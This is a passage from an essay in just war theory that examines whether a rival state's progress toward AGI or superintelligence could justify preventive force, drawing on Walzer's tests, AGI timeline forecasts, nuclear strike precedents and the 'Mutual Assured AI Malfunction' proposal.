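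If an attack can be called imminent when its time and place are unknown, imminence becomes much weaker evidence that the attack will happen. A government that does not know when or where an attack will come often does not know whether it will come at all.

Schmitt, writing the following year, kept more of the old rule. He thought it absurd to make a state "take the first hit" when it could defend itself by acting sooner, especially now that a first blow could be devastating and almost instantaneous. He argued that a state may strike during the "last possible window of opportunity" to defend itself, even if the attack is more than hours away. However, the attack must be almost certain to come, and the aggressor must have "irrevocably committed itself" to it. The length of the window varies with the case, and weak states may act sooner than strong ones facing the same threat because they have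 more to lose by waiting.

The emergency argument about AI uses this test's window condition but omits its commitment condition. It includes no claim that China has irrevocably decided to do anything.

### Is the last chance what matters?

The last-window reading is more plausible than international lawyers generally think. Suppose a man has swallowed a poison that will kill him in a week, and the antidote works only if he takes it within the hour. He faces an emergency now, even though his death is a week away. If the closeness of a harm matters largely because it shows that time for other remedies has run out, a state should be able to act whenever that time runs out, even if the harm comes much later.

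The idea also has a respectable history. Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, held that a state may forestall a danger in proportion to how probable and serious it is, and that when the safety of the state is at stake "our foresight cannot extend too far". In a 1997 ruling on a dam dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice said that a peril could be imminent however far off it was, provided that it was certain and inevitable. Walzer declines to say how many days or months ahead a state may strike first, but he thinks that Israel faced a real deadline in 1967. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel had to call up reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, so it had little time for diplomacy.

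Each of these cases involved more than a deadline. The man has already swallowed the poison. The Court required certainty, and as Lubell points out, it was dealing with environmental damage, which scientists can assess, rather than another government's intentions. Egypt had massed its troops and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. An AI forecast involves both a technical assessment, as in the dam case, and a judgment about a government's intentions, as in the Egyptian case. One can try to extrapolate from past progress how capable systems will be in three years, but what the Chinese government would do with them is a guess.

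Predictions also get less reliable the further ahead they reach, which is Lubell's main objection to the last-window reading. If an attack is expected in three years rather than next week, there is much more time for governments to fall, technologies to fall short, or somebody to find a peaceful way out. So a state that acts on its last chance to prevent a harm years away will often use force against something that would never have happened. Lubell makes one concession, for weapons of mass destruction. A government that would normally act only if it were 95 per cent sure that a specific attack was coming might reasonably act at 80 per cent if the attack were nuclear. But even this lower threshold does not help a state that cannot identify a specific attack.

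Governments have used the last-window argument to justify attacks, with poor results. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, it said it could not wait because attacking the reactor once it was running would have had much worse consequences. The Security Council condemned the attack, and Britain said there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity" for it. In June 2025 Israel told the Council that it had attacked in the last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons.

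Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a post on an international law blog written after those strikes, reports that few states accept the test. Britain, the United States, Australia and perhaps Israel have claimed a right to use force on that basis, while the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement insist on a restrictive reading of Article 51. This is strong evidence about the law but weaker evidence about morality, since a majority of governments can be morally wrong.

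The more troubling part of the post concerns a change in the test for a lawful first strike. When Schmitt applied the test to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he wrote that the enemy must have the capability to attack and have decided to do so, and that the defender must be about to lose its chance to defend itself. In 2025 nobody claimed that Iran already had a nuclear weapon, and he thought it reasonable to count the "likelihood of near-term acquisition" as capability. Opinio Juris asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition has to be. Schmitt had reasons for the change, among them that Iran could assemble a weapon quickly and store it deep underground. But software is even easier to copy and hide than a warhead, so the change would make it easier for someone to extend the test to AI.

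Even a careful scholar who demands near certainty can be wrong about a threat. In his original article, Schmitt proposed a test with that standard, but he also took it as established that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was still secretly developing weapons of mass destruction despite United Nations inspections. After the American invasion, investigators found no stockpiles.

### Four dates

The danger depends on four events, and a forecast of when AGI will exist gives a date only for the first. Somebody has to build AGI, China has to have it before the United States does, China's lead has to grow into a decisive strategic advantage, and its government has to use that advantage against other peoples. The last three could happen later or never, so even a correct forecast that AGI is three years away would not show that the danger is three years away.

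The history of the atomic bomb shows how far apart such dates can be. The United States had the bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In 1948 an American could have said, correctly, that the last chance to keep the bomb from Stalin was about to pass, yet the Soviet Union never used a nuclear weapon in war. An advocate of the emergency argument can fairly answer that deterrence prevented it, and that a decisive advantage in AI is by definition one that deterrence cannot check. But then whether the danger is imminent depends on when a lead would become decisive, and a forecast of AGI does not give that date. Even Aschenbrenner mostly thinks in terms of a lead of years. Before a lead became decisive, AGI would have to develop into something far more capable, and someone would have to manufacture the drones and sensors.

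Suppose AGI will arrive in January 2030, and the only measure that could stop China from getting it first takes 18 months to work. A state would have to start that measure by July 2028. On the last-window reading, it could claim an emergency then, even though AGI would not yet exist and China's leaders might have decided nothing about how to use it.

That date depends on the assumptions. If China would need two more years to turn AGI into a decisive advantage, and the measure would still work during those years, the last moment to begin is July 2030. If the state has a faster measure, such as an act of sabotage that takes a month, it can wait until December 2029. So the slower a state's remedies are, the earlier it can claim an emergency, and a government could bring the date forward by neglecting the faster ones. Bellamy similarly complained that the RAF had created its own lack of alternatives.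 With AI, a government that sees the problem in 2026 still has time to prepare a better measure.

The readings give different answers for October 2026, even assuming that AGI arrives in January 2030. Under Webster's formula nothing is imminent, because nobody has identified an attack that China is preparing to make with AI. The danger also fails Schmitt's original test. The window will stay open for another 21 months, and China neither has the system nor has irrevocably committed itself to attacking anyone with it. His relaxed test of 2025 might be met without the system, but it still requires a decision to attack. If one drops that requirement too and considers only the window, the danger is not yet imminent.

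Only the 2002 National Security Strategy could support a claim of imminence today, because it lets the size of a threat make up for uncertainty about its date. But it was designed for enemies that the Bush administration believed deterrence could not restrain. It describes the Soviet Union as a cautious adversary that generally accepted the status quo, and says that deterrence was an effective defence against it. China is also a nuclear-armed great power. To apply the strategy to China, one would have to show that its leaders are more reckless than the Soviet leaders were, or that superintelligence would make deterrence useless.

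### When forecasters expect AGI

January 2030 was an assumption. Published forecasts and targets differ by more than twenty years, partly because people are forecasting different things.

The earliest dates come from AI companies. OpenAI (2026) announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the company has an interest in sounding confident, and the target concerns AI research alone. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

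Some forecasters outside the companies extrapolate from the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it grows six- to eightfold in a year. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the community's estimate in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

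The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

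Subtracting 18 months from each date gives the last moment to begin the countermeasure in the example.

| Forecast or target | Date | Last start for an 18-month measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | February 2027 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | April 2031 |
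| Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2048 or 2049 |

The last column assumes that a decisive advantage would follow at once, which favours the emergency argument. Even so, depending on the forecast, the test places the last chance to act last month, next year, in 2031 or in the late 2040s.

Anyone worried about a decisive advantage has some reason to take the early dates at the top of the table seriously, despite the experts' forecast of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's definition of AGI is also stricter than this argument needs. A system that could do AI research but could not match a good barrister would not meet the definition, yet it would matter most if AI is going to improve itself.

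The spread of forecasts is a reason to doubt that the imminence condition holds. A government has to know roughly when the danger will arrive to say that this is the last chance, and these sources differ by more than two decades. If AGI is due in 2032, a government loses nothing by waiting a year under the last-window reading, and it will know more by then.

An advocate can reply that uncertainty about the date is a reason to act. If there is a one in ten chance that the window closes this year, a prudent government should act as though it will. People reasonably insure their houses against fires they do not expect, and a government might well spend heavily on security and research because of a one in ten chance. But the person who takes out insurance normally pays for it, whereas under Walzer's exemption foreign civilians would bear the harm of the government's precaution. And if a small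 chance of an early date were enough, the imminence condition would be met every year until AGI arrived, and would no longer distinguish an emergency from ordinary times.

None of these dates is a forecast that China will have AGI first. OpenAI's target is for its own systems, so if the last chance to stop a rival passed in September 2026, it was China's chance to stop the United States.

### Danger without warning

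Someone who expects a fast takeoff may see the search for a date as beside the point. In a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion carries AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months or even weeks, leaving almost no interval between AGI and a decisive advantage. It might also happen out of sight. Satellites can photograph troops on a border, but a rapidly improving AI system looks from outside like a warehouse using a lot of electricity, so a state that waited for a visible mobilisation would never see one.

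This is a stronger form of the 2002 argument about hidden weapons, and it has the same weakness. If the theory of fast takeoff is right, the danger will come without warning, but there will also be no warning if the theory is wrong, because there will be nothing to warn of. A government therefore cannot tell from the absence of signs which case it is in. The closeness of a danger was supposed to provide evidence that it was real, that the enemy had committed itself and that nothing else would work. A government that can explain why this evidence will be missing still does not have it.

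Lubell considers a similar problem with terrorism, where a state may not know who will attack, when or where. He concludes that a claim of self-defence against such a threat either fails or depends on dropping the imminence requirement. He thinks it would be more honest to argue openly for abolishing the requirement than to stretch it until it means nothing. Anyone who bases a claim of an AI emergency on fast takeoff faces the same choice. They could argue that imminence is an outdated condition for this technology and defend another safeguard in its place, but they cannot also claim that the condition is met.

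A fast takeoff might still be partly visible, however. AI would presumably do a growing share of AI research before taking it over, and outsiders can look for that. OpenAI's announcement about its research intern is evidence of this kind, though it comes from the company itself and concerns an American laboratory. Spies, published papers and chip purchases could reveal something comparable about a Chinese one. Such evidence would give claims about timing some basis besides theory, but it would not show what the Chinese government intended to do.

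Insisting on evidence could lead to enormous harm. If fast takeoff is real and a hostile government reaches AGI first, a state that waited for proof will have waited too long. Lubell describes a choice between two kinds of mistake, using force against an attack that was never coming and failing to stop one that was. A lower standard of proof leads to more unnecessary uses of force but fewer failures to stop real attacks, and no standard avoids both mistakes.

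### An emergency that lasts for decades

Walzer accepted that a supreme emergency could last a very long time, which gives the emergency argument further support. He treated the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union as an emergency that had become permanent. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, recounts that Walzer reluctantly approved of deterrence, although it meant threatening to kill millions of enemy civilians. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it," Walzer wrote, and he thought that doing it would be so terrible that the threat seemed defensible by comparison.

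If he is right, a danger can last for years and still be imminent. By the early 1960s, Soviet missiles could reach American cities in about half an hour, and they could have been launched at any time during the decades of stand-off that followed. Similarly, a family living under a boulder that could fall at any moment is in imminent danger for as long as it lives there. If the family had only heard that somebody might one day haul a boulder up the hill, it might have good reason to worry, but it would not be in imminent danger.

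No Chinese superintelligence exists in 2026. If China held a decisive advantage that it could use at any time, Walzer's treatment of deterrence would suggest that other states were living in a standing emergency, even if China did not use it for twenty years. Until then, China more closely resembles a state that is trying to acquire nuclear weapons, which the United Nations panel gave as its example of a threat that is not imminent.

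Walzer's reluctant approval also covered only deterrence, a threat that kills nobody while it works. The emergency argument would go further and permit killing civilians for as long as the danger lasts, which may be generations. On Walzer's account, Britain's emergency ended in the summer of 1942, and the ordinary rule against killing civilians then applied again. In an AI race, people could claim with each new model that the last chance to act is about to pass, and the rule might never apply again.

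## Is a rival's AI programme a threat of the kind that justifies acting first?

A state does not always have to wait until an attack is imminent before it goes to war. Walzer has a separate test for striking first, "sufficient threat", which is looser about timing than his conditions for a supreme emergency. He thinks the *Caroline* formula would allow little more than a reflex, like throwing up one's arms to stop a blow. Under his own test, a state need not show that an attack is hours away, or even that the enemy has decided to launch one, so long as the enemy is already threatening it.

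Sufficient threat, the standard for acting first, is easier to meet than supreme emergency. If China's AI programme is not a sufficient threat, it can hardly amount to a supreme emergency.

An advocate can object that the two tests are about different things. Sufficient threat concerns whether one state may attack another, so it depends on what the other state has done. Supreme emergency concerns how much danger a community is in, whatever the source. If an asteroid could create an emergency, so could a laboratory whose staff wish nobody harm. Walzer's text gives this some support. He makes an exception for natural disasters when he says that people can be threatened only by someone who is threatening them. He also rejected Churchill's plan to mine neutral Norway's waters on the grounds that Britain was not yet desperate, which leaves open whether an emergency could override a neutral country's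 rights.

The objection shows that a programme could fail the test for striking first and still, in principle, create an emergency. It is strongest if the fear is that Chinese engineers will lose control of their own system. But the emergency argument is mainly about what the Chinese government would choose to do with an advantage. Judging that kind of danger requires evidence of the government's intentions and preparations, which is the evidence used in the test for sufficient threat.

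### Why growing power is not enough

For centuries European statesmen thought that a neighbour's growing power was itself a reason for war. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and politician, advised rulers to keep watch so that no neighbour became better able to harm them through conquest or trade. Walzer sets out the reasoning in two steps. A balance of power protects the liberty of Europe, so it is worth some sacrifice to defend. Fighting before the balance tips requires less sacrifice than fighting later at worse odds. The argument for acting before China pulls ahead is very close to this one, with AI in place of territory and trade.

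Walzer replies that power is always shifting, so rulers who reason this way will always have another war to fight. His deeper objection concerns the people who would be killed. It doesn't depend on forecasting how many wars there would be, which nobody could do without knowing how the wars that were never fought would have gone. Soldiers massed for an attack are serving an aggressive intention, but soldiers of a state that is merely growing stronger are doing what soldiers do everywhere, and Walzer thinks killing them because of a distant danger will always count against the attacker. The objection is stronger when the people killed are engineers who train language models.

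His historical example is the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1700 the childless king of Spain was dying, and his throne was offered to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had a long record of attacking his neighbours, and he refused to rule out that Anjou might one day inherit France as well. A British-led alliance went to war to stop the two kingdoms from uniting.

Vattel, writing half a century later, drew a general rule from the case. If a state that has shown itself unjust and ambitious is about to become much more powerful, its neighbours may demand guarantees and use force if it hesitates to give them. But he admitted that the allies had turned out to be "too suspicious". The war lasted until 1714. Anjou kept the Spanish throne but gave up his claim to the French one, which the allies could call a success. By 1719 France and Spain were at war with each other.

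Walzer thinks a mere increase in power is not even the beginning of a reason for war, because a state can become stronger without planning to hurt anyone. The Spanish had invited Anjou for reasons of their own. Britain could have answered with a closer alliance with Austria, and then waited to see what Louis did. Walzer replaces each part of Vattel's rule with a stricter one:

| | Vattel | Walzer |
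|---|---|---|
| Intent | Past signs of injustice, pride or ambition | Current and particular signs of an intent to injure |
| Power | A great increase in power is about to happen | Active preparation that makes the intent a real danger |
| Waiting | The rival will not give guarantees | Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk |

An American hawk could make a reasonable case against China under Vattel's rule. China's government has a repressive record, and superintelligence would be a greater increase in power than acquiring the Spanish empire. But Vattel required the worried state to ask for guarantees first. The United States and China agreed only in September 2026 to start a dialogue about superintelligence, so an attack now would be premature even by Vattel's eighteenth-century standard.

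### Three weeks in 1967

Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six Day War is the case that passes Walzer's test. In mid-May 1967 Soviet officials spread false reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. On 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began to move them into Sinai, and four days later it expelled the United Nations force stationed there. On 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, a step that Israel had said for a decade it would treat as a cause for war. A week later he announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Jordan placed its army under Egyptian command the next day. Iraq announced on 4 June that it was joining the alliance, and Israel attacked the following day.

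Walzer thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war, because Nasser would have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army on the border without fighting. Menachem Begin, who joined the Israeli cabinet days before the attack, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to strike. Walzer still calls the Israeli attack a clear case of legitimate anticipation. He argues that a victory for Nasser would have left Israel open to attack at any time, and that Nasser intended to put Israel in danger. Nasser had said so, and his military moves "served no other, more limited goal".

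Israelis were terrified in the weeks before the Six-Day War of 1967. They emptied the food shops and dug thousands of graves in the military cemeteries. Walzer counts this fear as "just" only because the danger was real and Nasser had meant to create it. He does not think fear alone gives a people the right to attack. American anxiety about Chinese AI, however sincere, therefore cannot justify acting first without evidence of such a danger.

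Walzer generalises from this case that states may use force "in the face of threats of war" whenever failing to do so would seriously risk their territory or political independence. The rule applies only to a state that already faces threats of war. Advocates of the emergency argument therefore can't rely on the clause about political independence alone, even though an opponent with superintelligence could certainly put that independence at risk.

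### China's stated aims

Since 2025, Chinese AI policy has been largely about using AI. In August of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, released *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. The cabinet wants adoption of new AI applications such as agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. A later plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for 1,000 model enterprises, a world-leading open-source ecosystem, and the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in factories.

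China wants to lead in AI, but wanting to lead in a technology is not an intent to injure anyone. The USSC, an Australian research centre on the United States, traces the 2025 policy to a 2017 Chinese government plan to make the country a global AI leader by 2030. If such an ambition counted as intent to injure, the American ambition for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance would be a worse threat. Walzer also rules out treating the boasts of political leaders as threats in themselves.

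Governments do not usually publish their plans for aggression, so Walzer looks at conduct as well as words. Rendall and colleagues do not see in China the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race, or any obvious public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite an NBC News report of October 2025 headed "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", so this may be changing. Their evidence could not rule out a secret programme, but an intent to injure that nobody has been able to observe would not meet Walzer's requirement that the intent be manifest.

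China's encouragement of open-source AI is also some evidence that it does not currently plan a sudden conquest, since a government that wanted superintelligence to itself would not normally help foreigners download its companies' work. But China could stop encouraging this once the models became dangerous enough, and companies can release one model while keeping a better one. Its openness today is therefore weak evidence of what it would do near the end of a race.

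The strongest evidence of hostile intent concerns Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. That is a threat against a political community. If China prepared an invasion and used AI to plan it, the AI would be part of the preparation, and on Walzer's account other states could come to Taiwan's defence. But the threat does not come from the AI programme, since it would exist even if China had no advanced AI. A threat to Taiwan also does not amount to an intent to rule the United States or Europe, which the emergency argument requires.

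### Is it preparation for war?

China's armed forces want AI, but the evidence is of ordinary military preparation. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported work on autonomous vehicles and data processing. Beijing announced a 7.2 per cent rise in its defence budget for 2025, though the published total has no separate line for AI.

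Walzer denies that the military preparation found in a "classic arms race" counts as a threat, "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". In an arms race each side can explain its weapons by pointing to the other's. A state that builds missiles because it fears its rival will behave much like one that builds them because it hopes to attack, so an observer can't tell from the missiles alone which it is. If the competition over AI is a race of this kind, then on Walzer's view it does not normally justify war.

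Breaking an agreed limit is more revealing. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, Germany was violating treaties that kept the area demilitarised, and it could not claim that it was only doing what everyone did. No treaty limits how many AI chips a country may own or how capable its systems may become. A Chinese company that smuggles chips breaks American export controls, but China never agreed to them. The closest thing to an agreed limit may be the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but China could train the largest model in the world without violating it.

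The new dialogue could change this if the two governments agreed on a limit, for instance on systems that improve themselves without human supervision. A secret violation would then be evidence of the kind Walzer accepts. The violator could no longer excuse its work as ordinary competition, although the violation would not prove that it meant to attack. Governments that worry about a hidden Chinese project therefore have a reason to negotiate limits even if they expect China to break them.

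The best reply to Walzer's remark is that a race to superintelligence would differ from the classic arms races he had in mind. A state that fell behind in battleships or missiles could usually catch up, but that would be impossible if the first state to reach superintelligence gained a permanent and decisive advantage. This difference would weaken the comparison with older arms races, but it would not make racing evidence of an intention to attack. Both sides would have an excellent defensive reason to race, so racing would reveal even less about their aims than it did in the older cases.

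### Hospitals and armies

Civilian and military AI are also much harder to tell apart than merchant ships and battleships. The same model, running in the same data centre, can read X-rays for a hospital, write software for a bank and sort satellite photographs for an army. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats this as a reason to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which also have both peaceful and catastrophic uses.

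An observer who sees only a Chinese data centre cannot infer an intention to attack, because the centre could have civilian or military uses. For the same reason, a worried American can say that every such centre is a potential weapons plant and that no inspection of the building would show otherwise. Walzer inferred Nasser's purpose from the fact that his moves had no more limited goal, and armoured divisions in Sinai had no civilian use. Almost everything China is building for AI has an obvious use in an economy with a shrinking workforce, and the government has published targets for putting it to that use.

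Nuclear technology is easier to judge than AI because it has physical thresholds. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb generally needs about 90 per cent. A country that enriches far beyond what its reactors need has to explain why. Nobody has found a comparable measure for AI. A bigger model is better at medicine and probably also at designing weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are hard to count and that assessments of them are often wrong.

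### What waiting would cost

In 1967, Israel's position worsened with each week it waited. Its diplomacy mostly showed that Western governments would not put pressure on Egypt, its reservists had to go home eventually, and its enemies were gaining allies.

The American position in October 2026 is different. Trump says that the United States is ahead. Waiting gives it better evidence about Chinese capabilities and time to improve its own defences. The government has also relaxed its controls on chip sales, for example by allowing the American chip designer Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race. Selling China equipment for its AI programme is also hard to reconcile with a claim that the United States is entitled to bomb that programme.

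Waiting would be riskier if China were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be especially likely then, because the prospect of falling permanently behind might make leaders willing to risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Walzer's test requires weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of fighting. China has nuclear weapons, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a war could easily begin. Cyberattacks might not stop a Chinese project, and missiles aimed at data centres could start the disaster they were meant to prevent. Unlike Israel, which could reasonably expect a first strike to make it safer, the United States could not expect that from attacking a nuclear power.

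### Two attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for attacking a rival's technology are Israel's strikes on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started running. Iraq had never made peace with Israel, but it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and international inspectors were monitoring the reactor. Iraq then secretly pursued a bomb by enriching uranium, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to have one.

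Israel had a stronger case against Iran in June 2025. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's disappearance for decades, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in the previous year. It held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far more than its power reactor needed. On 12 June, the day before the Israeli attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. So Iran had violated an agreed limit, which is the exception Walzer makes in his remark about arms races. But American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

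The United States joined the attack on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites. Within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, and outsiders knew less about where its enriched uranium was than before the attack.

Many people would still call both attacks preventive. Scott Silverstone, who has written a book on preventive war, argued in a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council that the arguments for striking Iraq, Iran and North Korea rested on fear of what a growing rival might do later, never on an attack in its final stages. Walzer took a similar view of the planned invasion of Iraq. The Wilson Quarterly's *Debating Preemptive War* quotes his remark from September 2002 that nobody expected an Iraqi attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday", so there was nothing to pre-empt.

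An attack on China's AI programme would be harder to justify than the strikes on Iraq or Iran. A nuclear bomb, unlike advanced AI, has no peaceful use. Israel and its enemies also knew roughly what a bomb could do, whereas nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible soon or would be decisive. Iran had broken an agreement, but China has not signed one on AI capabilities. A reactor is a single building that takes years to replace, while engineers can copy a finished AI model to another data centre. China could also respond with nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq nor Iran had.

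### If the capability is the weapon

The best argument for acting first is that the AI capability is itself the weapon, so a state has to respond to it whatever its rival currently intends. Intentions are private, and they change. An aggressive leader may replace a cautious one, or a cautious leader may lose his caution when he discovers that nobody can stop him. With ordinary weapons there is usually some delay between a change of mind and an attack, because armies have to mobilise. A state with a decisive advantage in AI could strike at once, and others would learn of its intentions too late to respond.

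In the eighteenth century, Vattel held that a state's power threatens others only if it also has the will to injure them. But he added, with regret, that we can almost always assume a state has the will to oppress others if it could do so with impunity. He wrote that if a stranger in a forest points a musket at a traveller, the traveller need not wait to learn whether the stranger means to fire.

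Some of Walzer's own writing also supports the argument. He defended Israel's 1967 attack partly because Israel would otherwise have been open to attack at any time, and other states would be in the same position if China had superintelligence. In his 2002 article on Iraq, he also conceded that weapons of mass destruction may have narrowed the difference between pre-emptive and preventive war, because they can be delivered too quickly for anyone to debate a response. A superintelligent system that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces would narrow it further.

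But the argument applies only to a capability that someone already has. A musket pointed at a traveller is a threat, while a neighbour who is studying how to make muskets is at most a worry. China is still studying how to build superintelligence, as are the American companies. The case for acting now, because nothing can be done once a rival has superintelligence, is the last-window argument again. It depends on a reliable forecast of what the rival will build and how it will use it.

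The argument would also justify attacks that its advocates would reject. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and Soviet leaders could not know what a future president would do with it. If a rival's capability were enough to justify attacking first, Stalin would have been entitled to attack. The same reasoning would entitle the United States, Russia and China to attack one another today, because each could destroy cities on another continent within about an hour, and a change of leader could make any of them more dangerous.

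China itself provides a precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. China was then a poor revolutionary state under Mao Zedong that had fought American troops in Korea, and its intentions could easily have been made to look frightening. It has never used a nuclear weapon. That does not prove the fears were foolish, since deterrence may have restrained it and the result could have been worse. But an attack in 1963 would have killed people to prevent a war that did not happen, and nobody would have known afterwards that the war was not coming.

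Someone convinced that a Chinese advantage would be decisive and irreversible may not be persuaded by any of this. They may object that, under Walzer's test, a people must stake its freedom on another government's goodwill, with no way to recover if that trust proves mistaken. This is a serious objection, but accepting it means abandoning the idea that a threat requires someone to be threatening, and returning to Bacon's view that a neighbour's power is reason enough to act first.

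### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known attempt to build a policy on that view. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to build superintelligence by itself endangers all the others, because it will either lose control of the system and put everyone at risk, or keep control and become "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". They distinguish a lead that would let a state subdue its enemies without upsetting nuclear deterrence from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at its mercy.

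"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects rivals to use cyberattacks and strikes to stop any state that tries to build superintelligence alone. It calls this "preventive sabotage" and argues that no major power would dare to try, because every other could sabotage the attempt. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and suggests that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, open their data centres to some scrutiny, and build them far from cities.

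The word "preventive" is accurate because the trigger is a bid for dominance, whether or not the state making it has threatened anyone. The argument is also about strategy, and does not show that the sabotage would be right. Much of the sabotage described falls short of war. A cyberattack that ruins a training run may kill nobody, so it needs far less justification than an invasion and does not require a supreme emergency.

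The scheme could nevertheless make Walzer's test easier to pass. If both governments publicly accepted that neither would build superintelligence alone, a secret project would violate an agreed limit. A unilateral red line, such as a model size that Washington announced it would treat as a threat, would not have this effect because China would not have agreed to it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would stay as mild as its designers hope. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks are the easiest measures to justify, but they are also the most likely to stop working as AI projects become better protected. If that happened, states could threaten each other only with missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would be dangerously unstable.

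China could make the same argument against the United States. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows that anyone who believes superintelligence would be decisive must also expect China and Russia to see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might then attack its data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. As evidence of American ambitions, Chinese strategists could cite Amodei, who has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". On Walzer's test, China would still have no right to strike, because the phrase only states an ambition, the United States has broken no agreed limit on AI, and its data centres also serve hospitals. Americans who accept this reasoning must also apply it to Chinese data centres.

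## Would the losing state lose its primacy or its political survival?

If China pulls ahead in AI and nobody stops it, Americans might lose some export markets, or they might lose the power to govern themselves. People who warn about losing the race rarely say which they mean. Only a loss far worse than ordinary defeat meets Walzer's severity condition. Anyone who argues that China's lead would be a supreme emergency therefore has to show both that the loss would be that severe and that a lead in AI would be enough to inflict it.

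### How bad does the danger have to be?

Walzer promised a "touchstone" for judging claims that a situation is extreme, but Primoratz finds four in his writing: a danger to morality itself, to many peoples, to one people, and to the "survival and freedom" of a political community.

In his 1988 lecture, Walzer described a prospect that "devalues morality itself" and leaves a people free to do whatever is militarily necessary. Primoratz dismisses this idea as unintelligible. An AI that could make almost everybody believe whatever its owner wanted might give it some meaning, but nobody has demonstrated persuasion on that scale.

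Primoratz thinks a danger to one people can be enough to justify breaking the rules, and that the case is stronger when more peoples are in danger. He does not think the loss of a state's independence is enough, and he points out that some states are so bad that their end would be an improvement.

An American who says that a Chinese lead threatens the nation's "survival and freedom" probably means that it threatens the nation's independence, but the phrase can also mean extermination, which makes the threat sound worse.

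Primoratz then drops enslavement as well, even though Walzer pairs it with extermination. He thinks the word covers too much. It can mean ancient slavery, the fate that the Nazis planned for the peoples of Eastern Europe, or the less extreme oppression that people meant during the Cold War by "enslaved nations". All of these are appalling, but people would prefer any of them to extermination, and enslaved people can hope that somebody will free them.

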